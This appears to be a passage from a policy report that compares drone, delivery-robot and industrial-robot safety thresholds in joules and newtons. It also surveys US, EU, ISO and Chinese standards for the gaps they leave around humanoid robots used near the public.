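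Because the threshold describes an injury, a drone with a soft or crumpling body may carry more than 15 joules if it hurts no more than a 15-joule impact from a rigid object, which gives manufacturers a reason to add padding. The rule separately bans cutting parts because energy is a poor guide to cuts. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, compared this ban to the road-safety agency's reasoning about car windows, that cuts to the face are relatively minor injuries but can be disfiguring.

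Category 3 drones, which are allowed the higher threshold, face tighter limits on flying over people. They may not fly over open-air crowds. Except at closed sites where everyone knows about the drone, they may pass over uninvolved people in the open but not stay above them.

A drone maker can show compliance by test, analysis or inspection. It describes its method to the FAA and explains how the method meets the requirement. Once the FAA accepts the method, the maker declares that the drone complies. The claim, evidence and explanation resemble a small safety case, although the FAA sets the threshold. The FAA can inspect the factory, watch the tests and withdraw its acceptance.

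Two details of the drone rules would be useful for robots. A drone's operating instructions must describe the modifications that leave it compliant, and a similar requirement for robots would help with spare parts and new grippers. A drone may also have several modes in different categories, provided that the pilot cannot switch between them by accident. A shop robot that uses more force after closing time would need the same protection against accidental switching.

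### European drone classes

The European Union (2025) limits how drones are designed. Class C0 drones must weigh less than 250 g and fly no faster than 19 m/s in level flight, which keeps their kinetic energy below about 45 joules. Class C1 drones have the same speed limit and must either weigh less than 900 g or transfer less than 80 joules to a human head when they hit it at terminal velocity. The mass limit is easier to check but less strict, since a 900 g drone flying at 19 m/s has about 162 joules of kinetic energy.

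A C2 drone may weigh up to 4 kg and, unless it has fixed wings, must have a slow mode that limits it to 3 m/s. In that mode its kinetic energy is at most 18 joules. As with a walking humanoid, however, limiting travelling speed does little to reduce the energy of a fall. If the drone's motors fail 30 metres up, it could reach the ground with almost 1,200 joules, ignoring air resistance.

### Delivery robots on pavements

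American states cap the mass and speed of delivery robots. Queen Mary University of London's *U.S. States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices* (2020) found that most states set the unladen weight limit between 80 and 120 pounds (36 to 54 kg), while three allowed 500 to 550 pounds.

Washington State's limits are among the stricter ones. The Revised Code of Washington's *Definitions* (2019) requires a device to weigh less than 120 pounds without cargo and travel no faster than 6 miles per hour (2.7 m/s), which limits its kinetic energy when empty to 196 joules. The Association of Washington Cities (2019) explains that companies certify themselves on a form, pay $50 per device, renew the certification every year and report injuries.

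Virginia raised its weight limit for delivery robots from 50 to 500 pounds in 2020, according to LegiScan's *Electric personal delivery devices; changes related to devices* (2020). Smart Cities Dive reported that the change would allow heavier robots such as Amazon's Scout, so the state seems to have raised the limit to fit the robots companies wanted to use. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* allows speeds of up to 10 miles per hour (4.5 m/s) on pavements and requires brakes and $100,000 of liability insurance. At that speed, a 500-pound robot has about 2,270 joules of kinetic energy, ten times as much as a 50-pound one.

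Pennsylvania law counts a delivery robot as a pedestrian and limits its weight to 550 pounds without cargo, according to PennDOT's *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021). OTMA, a transport association in Pittsburgh, lists a speed limit of 12 miles per hour (5.4 m/s) in pedestrian areas and a maximum height of 72 inches (1.8 m). A robot of the largest permitted size with evenly spread mass could tip over if it hit a kerb at 1.7 m/s, less than a third of the permitted speed.

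Crash tests suggest that robots within these caps can still injure people. Washington's limits of 54 kg and 2.7 m/s are close to the mass and speed of a robot tested by Paez-Granados and Billard, which at 60 kg and 3.1 m/s had a 32% risk of seriously injuring a child's chest. Virginia and Pennsylvania allow robots that are both heavier and faster than any in those tests, so safety there depends on the robot or its remote operator detecting people.

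Washington's definition does not mention wheels, so a humanoid that carries parcels could qualify if it weighs less than 54 kg and operates at no more than 6 miles per hour. It could qualify without any test of what happens when it falls on someone.

### The weak class of industrial robots

ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots themselves, comes closest to premise 2. Its 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, list three conditions for Class I:

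- The moving parts of the arm weigh no more than 10 kg.
- The tool cannot move faster than 0.25 m/s.
- The arm cannot press with more than 50 N.

These conditions apply to the arm's maximum capability. Limits that depend on the robot's software or safety functions do not count, so an engineer has to measure the arm with those limits removed, as in the test plan for a humanoid.

Safety functions on a Class I robot normally need only performance level b, while those on a Class II robot generally need level d, which has a ten times stricter limit on dangerous failures. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the earlier standard did not lower the requirement for robots whose design already left little hazard. The installer may still need a higher level for a dangerous job, such as one with a sharp tool.

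Ferraro and colleagues note that 50 N is below the pain limits for every part of the body. It can still cause harm, since it is more than three times the median pain threshold at the jaw in the Mainz experiment and enough to tip over a small child. A blow could also exceed the limits, because the collision model gives more than 130 N on the skull at 0.25 m/s if the arm's effective mass is above about 3 kg.

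The class is of little use for humanoids anyway. The mass of a moving base counts towards the 10 kg, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II. The standard also covers only workplaces that exclude the public and admit working adults, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

### Which limits would suit a humanoid

The table converts the thresholds to joules. "Transferred" means energy that reaches the person, and "carried" means the machine's kinetic energy before impact. The figures for delivery robots exclude cargo.

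| Rule | Limit | Energy | What the maker or operator must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drones, Category 1 | 250 g | 250 J carried at the general limit of 100 mph | Neither a safety case nor a conformity test |
| US drones, Category 2 | Injury from 11 foot-pounds | 15 J transferred | Conformity by test, analysis or inspection |
| US drones, Category 3 | Injury from 25 foot-pounds | 34 J transferred | Conformity by test, analysis or inspection |
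| EU drones, C0 | 250 g, 19 m/s | 45 J carried | Conformity assessment |
| EU drones, C1 | 80 J to the head, or 900 g | 80 J transferred, or 162 J carried at 19 m/s | Conformity assessment |
| EU drones, C2 in slow mode | 4 kg, 3 m/s | 18 J carried | Conformity assessment |
| Washington delivery robots | 54 kg, 2.7 m/s | 196 J carried | Neither; self-certification |
| Virginia delivery robots | 227 kg, 4.5 m/s | 2,270 J carried | Neither; insurance |
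| Pennsylvania delivery robots | 249 kg, 5.4 m/s | 3,590 J carried | Neither; state authorisation |
| Industrial robots, Class I | 10 kg, 0.25 m/s, 50 N | 0.3 J carried | Conformity test |

The drone thresholds allow much harder blows than the contact limits for robots. If head tissue absorbs 15 joules, the collision model gives a peak force of about 2,100 N, 16 times the skull limit. The drone figures are far too high for ordinary contact, because a shop robot may touch people every day, while a drone normally hits a bystander only when something has gone wrong. They could, however, provide the weaker criterion that premise 3 requires for rare falls.

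The next table applies them to two humanoids, using the rod model and an adult's head mass. The smaller robot has the dimensions of the one built by Ficht and colleagues. The standing child is a five-year-old for the taller robot and a toddler for the shorter one, which has less distance to fall. The energy transferred includes both the energy that compresses the tissue and the energy that sets the head moving.

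| Falling robot | Energy transferred to a standing child's head | Energy transferred to a seated child's head |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 m, 30 kg | 46 J | 84 J |
| 1.1 m, 14.5 kg | 8 J | 26 J |

The taller robot exceeds both American thresholds whether it falls on a standing toddler or a seated child. The shorter one stays below 15 joules for the toddler and below 34 joules for the seated child. A limit of this kind would favour short, light humanoids without banning legged robots. Before adopting one, a regulator would have to check the threshold against injury data for children. Even in the mildest of these four falls, about 5 of the 8 joules compress the tissue, which gives a peak force of about 1,200 N in the collision model.

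An energy threshold cannot protect a trapped finger, so a humanoid rule would also need a force limit, measured as Class I requires but probably lower than 50 N. The ban on parts that cut skin could apply to humanoids almost unchanged, as long as it also covered tools. The 10 kg and 0.25 m/s limits would not suit humanoids, because even the smaller robot weighs more than 10 kg, and walking one metre at 0.25 m/s would take four seconds.

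### The robot standards and the gap between them

No current standard fully covers a legged robot in a shop or home. The table shows the stage each relevant standard had reached by mid-2026. All set requirements for a maker or user to meet, and none of their published scopes mentions a safety case.

| Standard | Subject | Stage | People nearby | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Published in 2025 | Working adults only | Conformity |
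| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Public excluded or restricted | Conformity |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Final draft, awaiting approval | Public included | Conformity |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft | People of any age or ability | Conformity |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots | Parts 1 to 3 published | Trained people | Conformity |

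ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, covers legged or wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. It excludes robots in non-industrial use, for which it lists ISO 13482 as a possible source of requirements. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a humanoid steered remotely through a factory would fall outside it. A second part will cover the installation of balancing robots.

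The draft revision of ISO 13482 applies to commercial premises and homes. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* says it considers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, but its published scope does not mention balance or falling. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* points out that the standard was not designed for two-legged walking or for decisions made by AI.

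ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, does not close the gap either. Its definition of service robots is broad enough to include robots used near children, but it excludes any that ISO 13482 covers.

American standards leave the same gap. ANSI, the US standards institute, describes R15.08 as guidance mainly for industrial sites where people have learned to work safely with mobile robots. Part 1 sets requirements for the robot, Part 2 sets requirements for its installation, and Part 3, new in 2026, covers the user's responsibilities. The publisher reaffirmed Part 1 the same year without technical changes to the 2020 text.

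A shop that wants to use a humanoid would therefore have to combine the service-robot standard's rules on contact with the industrial draft's rules on balance, and then justify the combination. That justification would amount to a safety case, although no standard requires one.

The IEEE study group calls stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoid standards. Prather and Keller report that most existing standards assume a robot is fixed in place or stable without power, and that standards bodies most urgently need measures of stability and ways to validate them. A regulator cannot set an acceptable rate of falls until engineers agree on which disturbances to test and what counts as a fall. The group concludes that humanoids need an accepted safety standard before they work around the public or untrained people.

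Research may not fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires makers to assess a machine's risks and reduce them, starting with the design. They must record the assessment and test results in a technical file, check the machine against a list of essential safety requirements and declare that it conforms. The technical file is written for a conformity assessment, but it contains much of what a safety case needs.

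Makers can assess most machines themselves. Some products need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a network that detects people but stops learning before the robot is sold. The question would not arise for a robot that relied only on weak motors for safety.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that recent delays to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, do not postpone the start date of the Machinery Regulation. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, identifies the delaying law as Regulation 2026/1744.

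*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) explains that the amendments removed machinery and its AI safety components from the EU AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, a robot that uses AI to detect people will be subject mainly to the general machinery requirements, perhaps for a year and a half after the Regulation takes effect. Ståhl and Romani also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could leave systems such as AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category.

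Makers often show conformity by following standards that the EU has officially listed. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed the 2025 editions of ISO 10218 on 7 September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive, which the new Regulation replaces in January. Makers of humanoids have even less to follow. Le Fil Robotique describes a guide that reviewed five ISO texts on humanoids and legged mobile robots, none of which had been published at the time.

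### AI inside a safety function

Conventional safety standards mainly address faults, not the recognition errors of a neural network that is running correctly. ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, have been drafting the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 to set requirements for AI in safety functions.

It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety methods. The second needs additional measures, such as further testing or a conventional monitor that can overrule the AI. For the third, nobody has yet identified sufficient measures.

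The specification covers the evidence for a safety function, so it does not require a safety case for the whole robot or a test of how hard the robot hits. It matters most for strong robots like Digit 5, whose safety depends on detecting people.

### American and Chinese rules for humanoids

The United States has no federal rule that sets energy thresholds for humanoids near the public, as the drone rule does for drones. The main robot standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. Robot Today describes R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, and R15.108, a technical report that helps makers analyse the hazards of legged and balancing robots, including falls. R15.108 is guidance, so it doesn't require a safety case or a conformity test.

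China has moved faster on standards specifically for humanoids. In February 2026, its industry ministry published HEIS, a framework covering components, whole robots, AI, safety and applications. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry later proposed developing at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing robots and grading their capabilities. In October, the market regulator approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates.

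These standards point towards conformity tests, but the tests would partly measure the robot's intelligence. HEIS grades intelligence on five levels, and Robot Today explains that the grade stays with the robot wherever it works. The American approach assesses a robot together with its task and workplace, so the robot needs a new assessment when it moves to another workplace. A safety case based on physical limits needs something from each approach, because motor strength stays with the robot while the presence of children depends on the place. A robot with arms strong enough to break a bone could still earn the highest intelligence grade, because the grade covers neither the robot's strength nor who is nearby.
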